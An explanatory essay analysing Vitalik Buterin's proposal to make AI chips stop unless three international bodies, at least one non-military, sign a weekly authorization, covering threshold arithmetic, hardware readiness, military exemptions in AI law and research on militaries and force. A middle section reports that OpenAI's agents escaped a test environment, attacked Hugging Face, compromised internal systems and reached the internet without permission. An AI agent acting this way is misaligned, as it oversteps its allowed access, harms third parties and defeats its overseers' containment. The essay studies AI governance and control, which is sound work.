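# Requiring a non-military key holder for AI compute: definition, verification and enforcement

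## The weekly-signature proposal and its condition on who signs

The largest AI systems run on great numbers of specialised chips, and researchers in a small field study whether governments could restrain dangerous AI development by controlling those chips. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed building the chips so that they stop working unless a group of international bodies keeps renewing their permission to run. Each body would be a key holder, meaning that it would sign the permission with its own secret cryptographic key. At least one key holder would have to be free of military ties. Buterin set out the proposal in a few sentences of a long essay.

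### Why AI needs chips in industrial quantities

Developers train an AI model by feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, a little at a time. The arithmetic adds up quickly. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above $10^{26}$ operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, so a single one would need some 3,000 years for a run of that size. A hundred thousand of them working together could in principle finish in under two weeks. (In practice it takes longer, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.)

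Developers accept the expense because using more computing power ("compute") has produced better models. A model's performance improves along a fairly regular curve, called a "scaling law", as its compute, data and parameters grow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade, and that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before.

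Chips are also convenient to regulate. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it around the world, but a chip is a physical object in one place. A few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC fabricates them, and ASML makes essential machinery for the factories. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. A rule about them could therefore leave nearly all other electronics alone.

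### Digital signatures, and a chip that stops without them

A digital signature is a number that accompanies a message and shows who approved it and that nobody has altered it since. The signer first generates a secret key $sk$ and a matching public key $pk$, which anyone may have. The signer then uses the secret key to compute a signature for the message $m$, $\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, m)$. Anyone with the public key, the message and the signature can check it by computing $\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which returns "accept" or "reject". The scheme is secure if nobody without $sk$ can produce a signature that passes the check, even after seeing any number of genuine ones. Signing does not hide the message.

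Phones and servers already check signatures at startup to block tampered software. The same check can control whether a chip works at all. Suppose a protected module attached to each AI chip stores the public keys of three bodies, and the message for week $t$ is "run during week $t$". The module lets the chip work that week only if it receives signatures $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \sigma_3$ on that message, each valid under the matching public key.

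Without the week number, the owner of a data centre could save one valid set of signatures and reuse it indefinitely. The module therefore needs a way to track time that the owner cannot tamper with, such as a protected clock or a "monotonic counter", which can go up but never down. O'Gara and colleagues list both among the components that such mechanisms would need.

The chip stops if no new signatures arrive by the end of the week. Nobody has to send a shutdown order, so there is no order for an operator to ignore or block. Unplugging the network cable guarantees that the chip will stop, because new signatures can't reach it.

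O'Gara and colleagues discuss the general idea as "offline licensing", in which a chip performs operations only while it has a cryptographic licence. The issuer can normally choose which chip owners get licences, which is part of the appeal for some governments. For example, the same researchers describe how a chip that reports its location might let authorities deactivate it if it turned up in a country under export controls. Buterin wanted a version in which the issuer cannot choose among chip owners.

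### The proposal of January 2025

Buterin (2025) defends a general philosophy of technology called *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the technologies that protect people and spread power around. People in AI safety had objected that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, too soon for defensive technology to mature. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of the earlier version of the argument, and so asked what regulation to support if the risk is high and time is short. The first answer was legal liability for harm. The second was the chip scheme, which Buterin would support if convinced that liability was too weak, though the essay openly admits that the scheme has holes.

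Its purpose is a soft pause, meaning a cut of roughly 90 to 99% in the world's available AI compute for one to two years, when warning signs have appeared and humanity needs time to prepare. This would set AI back substantially but fall well short of abolishing it. If the largest training runs shrank in proportion, then at the fourfold yearly growth that O'Gara and colleagues report, a 90% cut would set their size back by about twenty months and a 99% cut by about forty.

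Under the proposal, manufacturers would fit a trusted module to industrial-scale AI hardware but not to consumer hardware. The module would need signatures from three international bodies every week. All three must sign (a "3-of-3" threshold), so one refusal is enough to stop the chips. The signatures are device-independent, meaning that the signed message names no particular chip, owner or country, and a set of signatures that works on one chip works on every other. Buterin calls this all-or-nothing because the key holders have no practical way to keep one device running without authorizing all the rest.

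That last claim has a gap, because three key holders who wanted to favour one company could produce the weekly signatures and give them to it privately. Every chip would accept those signatures, but only the favoured company would have them. Buterin proposes, as an option, that chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record that many independent computers maintain together, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Chips would then accept only signatures that everyone could copy, so a secret authorization would fail. This requirement seems less optional than Buterin suggests, since without it equal treatment would depend on someone leaking the signatures.

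Equal treatment is a main aim of the proposal. Buterin objects that export controls rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and he rejects the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China. A legal order to shut down would also invite exemptions, especially for armed forces, whereas a chip that cannot distinguish between owners leaves little room for them. Buterin adds that inspectors could check compliance by examining hardware at random, and that the inconvenience of getting a signature every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

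The claim that hardware limits are "very robust to changes in technology" is shakier. Buterin argues that AI quality has depended on compute through several generations of the technology. Yet the same essay cites DeepSeek v3, a strong Chinese model that cost only about $6 million to train, as evidence that laws with a training-cost threshold go out of date. The two positions are partly compatible, because a stopped chip can neither train nor run a model, so the scheme does not depend on how developers divide their compute between the two. But it does depend on dangerous systems needing more than the 1 to 10% of compute that remains available during a pause, and methods that need less compute make that less likely. Buterin more or less concedes this. He expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and he describes the scheme as a stopgap.

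### The condition itself

On the choice of signatories, Buterin writes only that the signatures should come from "major international bodies, including at least one non-military-affiliated". The essay does not define the phrase, give an example of a body that would satisfy it or provide a procedure for deciding.

The sensible reading of the condition is that at least one of the three bodies must have no affiliation with any military. This leaves open what counts as an affiliation, and it allows the other two bodies any number of military ties. The words could also mean that a body qualifies by having some affiliation that is not military, so that a defence ministry with a university partner would pass, but Buterin can hardly have meant that.

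Buterin also doesn't explain why one such body is enough. One may suffice because, under the 3-of-3 rule, a single unaffiliated body could stop everything by withholding its signature. He may equally have asked for only one because he thought governments would accept that. His motive for requiring a non-military body is clearer, because he names militaries in the essay as the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

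### Later statements

Buterin returned to the pause in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centres. Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. Buterin replied on X the next day. According to Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, he would rather build a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% in an emergency, the same range as in January, than slow AI down immediately. He also wanted the debate to distinguish huge data centres from smaller or decentralized systems. Basu's account contains nothing about weekly signatures or who would give them.

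Almost a year later, Buterin (2026) attacked a different plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, which the blogger Scott Alexander had defended, safety-minded companies should race ahead of less careful rivals and use their lead to make AI safe. Several groups could each believe they are the responsible one, and Buterin sees in this the same jingoism as in cruder calls for national dominance. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a further suggestion, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights (its trained parameters) across several jurisdictions, so that no single organization could easily control all of them. This resembles the chip scheme in dividing control among parties who must cooperate, but the sandbox applies to one model at a time, while the weekly signatures would govern the hardware that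 all models run on.

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (November 2026) that stopping AI is possible but requires targeting the chips.

### How ready the hardware is

No such regime exists as of December 2026. No treaty or national law makes AI chips depend on a joint weekly authorization, and no group of three international bodies holds the keys.

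The individual components are closer to ready than the complete system. Checking a signature is routine, but it is hard to make the check impossible to remove when the chip's owner has physical access, plenty of money and perhaps the help of a government's laboratories. An attacker might disconnect the module from the processor or manipulate its clock. O'Gara and colleagues, whose assessment grew out of a workshop in August 2024, treat licensing as something that governments and developers might adopt in the future. They describe protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem. They also raise concerns about cost, the variety of chip designs and the long lead time between design and mass production. They advise doing the research early so that the option exists.

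Lead time also depends on the stock of older chips. Buterin's module would go into newly produced hardware, so chips already in data centres would keep running without signatures. Suppose that the world's AI compute doubles every year, that every new industrial chip carries the module from some date, and that nobody retires the old ones. The share of compute without the module would fall to a half after one year, a quarter after two, a tenth after about 3.3 and a hundredth after about 6.6. Faster growth or early scrapping would shorten the wait. On these assumptions, though, starting to fit modules only when the warning signs appeared would be years too late for a 90% cut.

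The cryptography has to last as long as the chips do, which has recently become less certain. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency pressed for a faster move to methods that can withstand quantum computers and warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The US standards institute, NIST, remains confident in its own quantum-resistant standards and wants organizations to adopt them faster (NIST 2026).

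A module that can check only one kind of signature would be equipment of this sort. Anyone who learned to forge that kind of signature could produce all three authorizations, and the forgeries would work on every chip because the signatures are device-independent. Designers could reduce the danger by giving the three bodies unrelated signature schemes, so that a forger would have to break all three. They could also let the module accept updates, but then whoever controls the updates could switch off the check.

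## What one non-military key holder can and cannot stop

The effect of requiring one non-military key holder depends on how many signatures the chips need. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, that holder can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If two of three signatures were enough, it could stop none of them, because two military-affiliated bodies could sign without it.

### Signatures to run, refusals to halt

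Suppose that there are $n$ key holders, that the chips need $m$ valid signatures each week, and that $k$ of the holders are military-affiliated. Those $k$ holders can keep the chips running by themselves if they can supply every signature needed:

$$k \ge m.$$

Halting takes a different number. A group of $g$ holders that refuses to sign leaves $n-g$ others, and the chips stop if the others number fewer than $m$. The group can therefore halt the chips alone if

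$$g \ge n-m+1.$$

The military-affiliated holders can do this if $k \ge n-m+1$, and the non-military holders if $n-k \ge n-m+1$. (Cryptographers have a version for rules more complicated than a head count. *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* (2012) defines the "dual" of a rule as the collection of groups whose complements are not authorized, which are the groups that can block.)

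The last inequality rearranges to $k < m$, so the non-military holders can halt the chips exactly when the military-affiliated holders cannot run them alone. A designer who wants to stop militaries from running the chips alone therefore has to let the non-military holders halt them.

| Threshold | Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to halt | Can one non-military holder halt alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
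| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | No, it takes two |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | No, it takes three |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | No, it takes three |
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 | No, all three must refuse |

Under 2-of-3, blocking a decision takes two refusals, because one refusal still leaves two signatures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of how states could jointly govern AI chips, gives the number of votes that can block a decision as the total minus the number needed to pass it, which is one too few. The study also mentions the arrangement in the table's last row, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough and disabling anyone's chips takes a consensus.

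Buterin had stated the general rule years earlier, for a different purpose. Some networks built on Ethereum, called rollups, have a "security council" that can override their software if it has a bug. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, Buterin required at least six of eight council members to agree, and required a "quorum-blocking group" to come from outside the organization running the rollup. A later post, *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), gives the size of that group as three ($8-6+1$), the fewest members who can block a decision. Base's *Security Council* page lists this requirement among the rules that the rollup had to meet. So "at least one" in the chip proposal is probably the same rule applied to 3-of-3, where one holder can block, and not just a low number that governments might accept.

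The count has to be of independent bodies rather than keys, since one body may control several keys. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a set of standards for rating rollups, treats all signers from one entity as a single signer and measures the smallest number of entities that could reach the threshold. If one organization held three of the keys in a 5-of-7 scheme, it could halt the chips by itself and would need only two other bodies to keep them running.

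Designers may well want to move away from 3-of-3, because it makes accidental shutdowns likely. Suppose that each body independently fails to sign one week in a thousand, because of a lost key, a strike or a flood. The world's AI chips would then stop by accident about once every six years under 3-of-3, compared with about once every 6,000 years under 2-of-3. In his 2025 post, Buterin does a similar calculation for the 6-of-8 council, giving each member a 10% chance of failing. There is a 3.8% chance that at least three members fail, which is enough to block a correct decision, but only about a 0.002% chance that six fail and can force a wrong one. Buterin warns that real members are not independent, since they could collude or be compromised by the same hack.

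Relaxing the threshold would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but doing so without changing the words "at least one" would remove the non-military body's power to halt.

### Membership or signature

The condition has two relevant readings. The membership reading requires at least one body in the group to be non-military. The signature reading requires every valid authorization to carry at least one non-military signature. Under 3-of-3, the two readings are equivalent because all three bodies sign every authorization.

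The membership and signature readings have different effects under a 2-of-3 rule. Suppose bodies A and B are military-affiliated and body C is not. The membership reading is satisfied once C holds a key, and A and B can then run the chips indefinitely without C. The signature reading rejects a joint authorization by A and B and accepts only A with C, B with C, or all three. C can then halt the chips alone by refusing to sign, while A and B can halt them only if both refuse. Governments that would accept an equal veto for every member might not accept giving one to C alone.

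The signature reading also gets weaker as non-military bodies are added. Take a 3-of-5 scheme with three military-affiliated holders and two non-military ones, D and E. If D refuses but E signs, E's signature and any two from the military side make a valid authorization. D and E must both refuse to block it. In general, if there are $u$ non-military holders and the rule asks for $q$ of their signatures, the number of them that must refuse is

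$$\min(u-q+1,\; n-m+1).$$

The second term is there because enough refusals from any holders will halt the chips. When $q=1$, the first term is $u$, so unless the overall threshold fails first, the chips halt only if every non-military holder refuses. A military that wants to keep the chips on needs only to win over the most compliant of these holders, or to have one ally among them whose ties nobody found. Setting $q=u$ avoids this by giving each non-military holder a veto, but it brings back the accidental shutdowns.

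The idea of treating groups of signers differently came partly from arms control. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, a 1989 cryptography conference paper, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, considered treaty actions that should be impossible unless every party agrees. Each nation could have its own internal rule, such as requiring two officers to act together, but the parties themselves were ones "none of whom can substitute for any of the others". A plain 2-of-3 threshold lacks this property because any two bodies can sign. Simmons's arrangement suggests another way to include several non-military bodies. They could share one seat in a 3-of-3 scheme and decide among themselves, say by three votes out of five, whether the seat signs. Three of the five would then have to refuse in order to block a signature.

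Putting the signature reading into cryptography can go wrong. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes*, define a rule of this kind, in which a set of participants $\mathcal{A}$ is authorized if

$$|\mathcal{A}| \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathcal{A}\cap\gamma_i| \ge t_i \text{ for every group } \gamma_i.$$

Here $t$ is the overall threshold and $t_i$ is the minimum from each group. Their definition requires at least one participant from every group, whereas the non-military condition would set the military group's minimum to zero. They examined a recently published scheme for splitting a secret under such a rule and proved that any $t$ participants could recover the secret, whichever groups they came from, so the group minimums had no effect. The scheme's designers had overlooked what an attacker could learn from the values it makes public.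 The scheme is safe from these attacks only when all participants must cooperate, and in that case the two readings agree anyway.

A chip can require a non-military signature with a simple module that checks separate signatures against separate public keys, counts the valid ones, and checks whether any comes from a key labelled non-military. The module has to store that label. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes wiring the public keys permanently into the chip's circuits so that nobody can reconfigure them. If the labels were stored the same way, a body that later acquired military ties would still count as non-military on every chip already sold.

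### What the military-affiliated holders can still do

Requiring a non-military key holder limits who can keep the chips running, but not who can halt them. Under a 3-of-3 rule, either of the other two bodies can stop the world's AI compute as easily as the non-military one can.

Preventing the military-affiliated holders from halting the chips alone requires $k \le n-m$, which allows none of them under 3-of-3 and at most two under 5-of-7. The same condition leaves at least $m$ other holders, who can run the chips by themselves. If the military-affiliated holders also cannot run the chips alone, the non-military holders can halt the chips as well as run them, and military signatures make no difference when the non-military holders agree. Armed states have little reason to join a scheme on those terms.

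A key holder's power also depends on what happens when a party withholds approval. Aarne and Petrie point out that when every party must approve a new restriction, it can't take effect until the party most tolerant of risk agrees. With weekly signatures, the chips stop unless every body signs, so the most cautious or most hostile body can stop them. Restarting them also requires every signature. Buterin wants a pause of one to two years, but the signature rule sets no time limit, so one body could extend it indefinitely.

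A chip scheme could require two of the three signatures to continue and all three to restart. Under that rule, a non-military key holder could not start a pause alone, but it could prolong one that others had started. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a similar rule in a model where the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it gets more computing power. Starting the agent takes a larger margin of support than keeping it running, so that it doesn't repeatedly switch on and off.

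Refusing to sign is most tempting for a body whose own chips don't depend on the signatures. Aarne and Petrie describe a participant that has found a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuses to approve anyone else's, which shuts down only its rivals' chips. They suggest letting a majority extend the current permission when the parties cannot agree. This would protect everyone from one hostile holder, but it would also turn 3-of-3 into 2-of-3 for as long as the extensions continued. Two military-affiliated bodies could then keep the chips running over the non-military body's objection, which the condition was supposed to prevent. Aarne and Petrie also note that with only three parties, any two could still threaten the third by withholding the extension.

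A participant may be able to avoid the lock by using chips built without it, which run without signatures. These could be old stock, consumer hardware, or chips from a factory that has left the scheme. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state able to make its own chips could leave such an agreement gradually by going back to unlocked ones, though others would have some time to react. If an army had enough unlocked chips, a refusal to sign by the non-military body would shut down the locked chips at universities and companies and leave that army further ahead than before.

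### Why exemptions are hard

For chips that do have the lock, the scheme is better protected against special treatment than ordinary safety laws or most other proposed chip locks. Buterin expects ordinary safety laws to exempt militaries, and the same exemption would be easy to build into most of those other locks.

A licence issuer can renew one customer's chips and not another's if each signed licence works on only one chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which each licence specifies a chip, and a chip rejects any licence that doesn't match its own identity. Petrie's later design puts thousands of small locks on each chip. Each lock generates a random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. Under either design, a regulator could pause everyone except the defence ministry by answering only the ministry's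 requests.

Buterin's weekly message is the same for every chip. To exempt an army during a pause, the key holders would have to produce signatures that could also restart every commercial data centre in the world, and the proof of publication would stop them from handing over the signatures in secret.

The number of signatures also differs. Petrie's calculation assumes a million chips with a thousand locks each and two licences per lock per day, or two billion licences a day. A service of that size would have to be automated, and adding another rule about who gets a licence would be a small change to its software. Signing three times a week doesn't require an automated service, so there would be no licensing software to which such a rule could be added.

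This has drawbacks. The chips need a protected way to track time, which nonces would make unnecessary. A stolen or smuggled chip would run as well as any other, because the key holders can't deny a licence to a single chip. Aarne and Petrie value device-specific licences partly because they would let a government show that chips it reported missing were really disabled. A non-military body that objected to one army's actions could respond only by stopping everyone's chips, which it would rarely dare to do.

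Designers could also lose this all-or-nothing property by accident. Petrie recommends different signing keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who obtained one set could not unlock them all. This is sensible security advice, but under Buterin's scheme it would let the key holders renew some batches and not others. If the chips sold to armed forces came from a separate batch, the key holders could again exempt the military.

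## The argument for keeping one key out of military hands

Buterin's essay gives reasons to worry about militaries and AI, but it never connects them to the choice of key holders. The connection takes four premises:

1. Militaries are the likeliest source of an AI catastrophe.
2. Safety rules exempt militaries.
3. A body with military ties would go on signing when it ought to stop the chips.
4. Military affiliation predicts that conduct well enough to choose key holders by it.

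Buterin's essay states the first two but omits the other two, without which the condition makes little sense. If bodies with military ties would stop the chips as readily as anyone else, it wouldn't much matter who held the third key.

Some arithmetic shows how much rests on the missing premises. Suppose that the danger is real, that each military-affiliated body would refuse to sign with probability $a$ and a non-military body with probability $b$, and that they decide independently. One refusal stops the chips under the 3-of-3 rule, so three military-affiliated bodies would stop them with probability $1-(1-a)^3$. Replacing one of the three with a non-military body raises this by

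$$(1-a)^2\,(b-a).$$

With made-up values of $a=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, the chance of a halt goes from about 49% to 74%. If $a=b$, the replacement adds nothing.

Assuming independence is generous, though, because bodies tied to allied armies would probably see the same intelligence and reach the same decision. If they always decide alike, three of them stop the chips only 20% of the time. Replacing one of them with an independent non-military body raises this to 68%, or to 36% if that body is no more cautious than they are ($b=0.2$). So there is a weaker argument for the condition, which assumes only that a non-military body would make different mistakes.

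### Whether militaries are the likeliest source

Buterin bases this claim on biosecurity, where he writes that militaries have shown over the last half-century that they are willing to do scary things and easily make mistakes. One example is the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, when a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released spores over the city. At least 66 people died, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Buterin adds that military use of AI is advancing rapidly, and points to Ukraine and Gaza.

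The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is a larger example. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform that runs on software from Palantir. The number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month. One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

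How much the AI contributed is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. It also reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November.

Minab is good evidence that armed forces will rely on AI in ways that kill people by mistake. It is weaker evidence for Buterin's claim that militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster involving superintelligence, because nobody lost control of the software. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do, and that the people in charge may have been unable to keep up.

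The incidents closest to Buterin's warning signs happened at a company. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes how thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards for a test of their hacking abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

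OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its controls. It later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. On 20 September, an agent that should have had no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but fell short of its safety standard. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

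On the public record, a private laboratory has come nearer than any military to the kind of accident that would justify a soft pause. But that record is lopsided, because OpenAI published a technical report on the September escape within a week, while the Pentagon has withheld its Minab findings for nine months. If an army's AI agents had broken out of a test environment, the army might well have told nobody. Armed forces also buy AI from companies, so a catastrophe could begin with a model that a company trained and an army deployed. Buterin's "most likely" is a reasonable guess about the future, but the events of 2026 don't confirm it.

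The argument does not need this premise. Stopping a reckless company's chips also means stopping the army's, so a body with military ties would have a reason to keep signing wherever the danger came from. This requires only that militaries depend on the chips and would hate to lose them.

### Exemptions in AI law

Buterin expects safety rules to exempt a government's own military and companies that cooperate closely with it. Recent AI law is mostly consistent with this expectation.

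The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a broad law on the sale and use of AI systems. Mishcon's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the clause on scope, shows that the Act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, regardless of the type of organization, so it covers a private contractor's defence work as well as an army's. Buterin predicted something similar about companies.

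The word "exclusively" does little to keep dual-use products inside the law. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages that precede its articles), which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, a system sold for civilian use falls outside the Act when somebody uses it for military purposes, even if they haven't modified it. The Act can therefore apply to a chatbot in a health ministry but not to the same chatbot in a defence ministry.

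The exemption may turn out narrower in practice. According to an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled it in the final stage of the talks, and a future court ruling could bring it into line with existing EU case law. Its boundary is also unclear, because the Act covers police work and national security is hard to separate from public security.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty on AI and human rights, does not cover national defence. States may choose not to apply it to their national security activities, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, including civilian research.

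The defence exclusion in the AI convention follows the Council of Europe's Statute, as the European Commission (2025) pointed out in a proposal on the convention. The organization has never dealt with defence, so the exclusion wasn't a concession that armies won in the negotiations.

The United Nations made a similar choice in August 2025, when the General Assembly limited its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the non-military domain (resolution 79/325). The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities.

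All three cases support the premise for general AI rules. But governments sometimes accept rules written specifically for their armed forces, such as the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. A chip scheme that covered military data centres would be more like those treaties than like the AI Act, and would probably be about as hard to negotiate as the treaties were.

These exemptions explain why Buterin prefers a lock in the hardware to a law, but they explain less about who should hold the keys. They also create a difficulty for the condition. People might propose the Council of Europe as a non-military key holder, but its Statute excludes defence matters. Refusing to sign would switch off armies' chips along with everyone else's, so a member state could object that the decision exceeded the Council's powers. A non-military key holder would need a mandate that explicitly covers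 military compute, which the civilian bodies now working on AI tend not to have.

### Whether a body with military ties would keep signing

The main reason to expect a military to resist a pause is how much capability it would lose. A soft pause would last one to two years, and an army that had built its targeting, intelligence and planning around AI would have to do without most of it for that time. The army that used the most AI would lose the most. In the Iran war, for instance, a pause would have weakened the United States far more than Iran.

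The response to Minab gives some idea of how a military handles a warning sign. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes may have been sensible, since outdated intelligence seems to have been part of the problem, but Central Command treated the disaster as a fault to fix while operations continued. By September, critics at a hearing in Washington were warning that AI targeting might move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

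Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, makes the related criticism in O'Connor's article that commanders use these systems to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If that is right, a key holder under the influence of these commanders or leaders would see a pause mainly as a loss of output.

Militaries can stop using a technology when they think it is unsafe. The US armed forces grounded all their V-22 Osprey aircraft for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen in November 2023. Grounding the Osprey was easier than a soft pause, however, because the danger was to their own crews and other aircraft could do much of the work.

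It is also unclear whether anyone else would do much better. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping its own training twice in 2026, but the two pauses add up to about 25 days. A one-year pause would be nearly fifteen times as long, and OpenAI would have to trust that its competitors had stopped too.

A body with military ties could keep signing in good faith, because people may disagree about when it ought to stop the chips. A defence ministry might accept that an AI system is dangerous and still believe that stopping is worse, because an enemy may have chips that don't need signatures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that states may be unwilling to limit their AI if they can't trust others to do the same, since limiting only their own could put them at a strategic disadvantage. The most plausible form of the premise is that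 a military-affiliated body, whose job is to give a lot of weight to the risk of falling behind an enemy, would need stronger evidence of danger before it stopped than a non-military one would.

### Studies of military background and the use of force

Nobody has studied how key holders for AI chips behave, because none exist. Political scientists have studied the related question of whether people with military experience are quicker to use force.

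*How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam, 2014) covers more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. It compares whether they had served in a military, seen combat or fought as rebels with how often they started wars and "militarized disputes", a category that includes threats and displays of force. The leaders most likely to start them were former rebels and those who had served in a military without seeing combat.

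In *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?*, Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver (2002) tested whether the share of veterans in the US executive branch and legislature predicted the country's behaviour in militarized disputes from 1816 to 1992. When veterans held a larger share of these positions, the United States was less likely to start a dispute but used more force once it had started one.

A supporter of the condition could cite Horowitz and Stam, and an opponent could cite the first half of Gelpi and Feaver. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Horowitz and Stam compare individual leaders around the world, while Gelpi and Feaver compare the makeup of one country's political elite over time. Gelpi and Feaver's measure also doesn't separate combat veterans from other veterans, the distinction that mattered most in Horowitz and Stam. But together the studies show that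 military experience doesn't always make people more aggressive. Its effect depends on the kind of experience and the decision people face.

A key holder decides whether to stop something that is already running. Gelpi and Feaver's second finding is perhaps the nearest match, since it suggests that veterans are reluctant to begin a dispute but commit fully once they have begun. That would be a bad trait in a body that has to interrupt a technology its own side is already using. The analogy is loose, though, because a dispute with another country differs from a decision about computer chips in almost every respect.

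The larger problem is that both studies are about individuals, mostly politicians who had left the armed forces. Their service could still affect their outlook, but nobody could give them orders or cut their unit's budget. A body with military ties could be staffed entirely by lifelong civilians and still have a reason to sign if a defence ministry paid for half its work. The studies suggest that designers probably don't need to worry much about a retired colonel on a civilian board, but they provide little evidence about an institution that depends on an army today.

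In *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan disputed the optimistic view that states with nuclear weapons will behave cautiously because nuclear war would be so destructive. He argued that professional militaries have shared biases, inflexible routines and narrow organizational interests that can lead to war even when it is against their country's interest. For example, officers tend to think that war is coming sooner or later, so they are tempted to fight while they have the advantage. In the early Cold War, some senior US officers argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but civilian leaders rejected the idea.

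Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), describes a case even closer to the weekly signatures. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base, where it had also put nuclear-armed missiles on alert. The test was scheduled and nobody cancelled it, though Soviet observers could have mistaken it for an attack. Signing a weekly authorization would also become routine, and an organization that is bad at interrupting its routines would keep signing.

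This is the best support for the idea that affiliation predicts conduct, but it has limits. Sagan worked from case histories and organization theory, so his work gives no value for $a$ in the formula above. A taste for preventive war may be peculiar to armies, but some of the other mechanisms, such as inflexible routines, are common to large organizations of every kind. Buterin's own essay complains that the World Health Organization, a major international body with no army behind it, failed for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne, a danger within its own field.

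The remaining case is modest. An institution's present interests probably affect its decisions more than its staff's backgrounds do, and a body that depends on a military has an interest in keeping military chips running. That makes $b>a$ likely, by an unknown amount. Sagan's history also gives some support to the weaker argument about different mistakes, because the civilians who turned down preventive war had different habits of thought from the officers who proposed it. But those civilians also had the authority to overrule the officers, and a key holder has that authority only to the extent that the chips enforce its decisions.

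### Force and expertise

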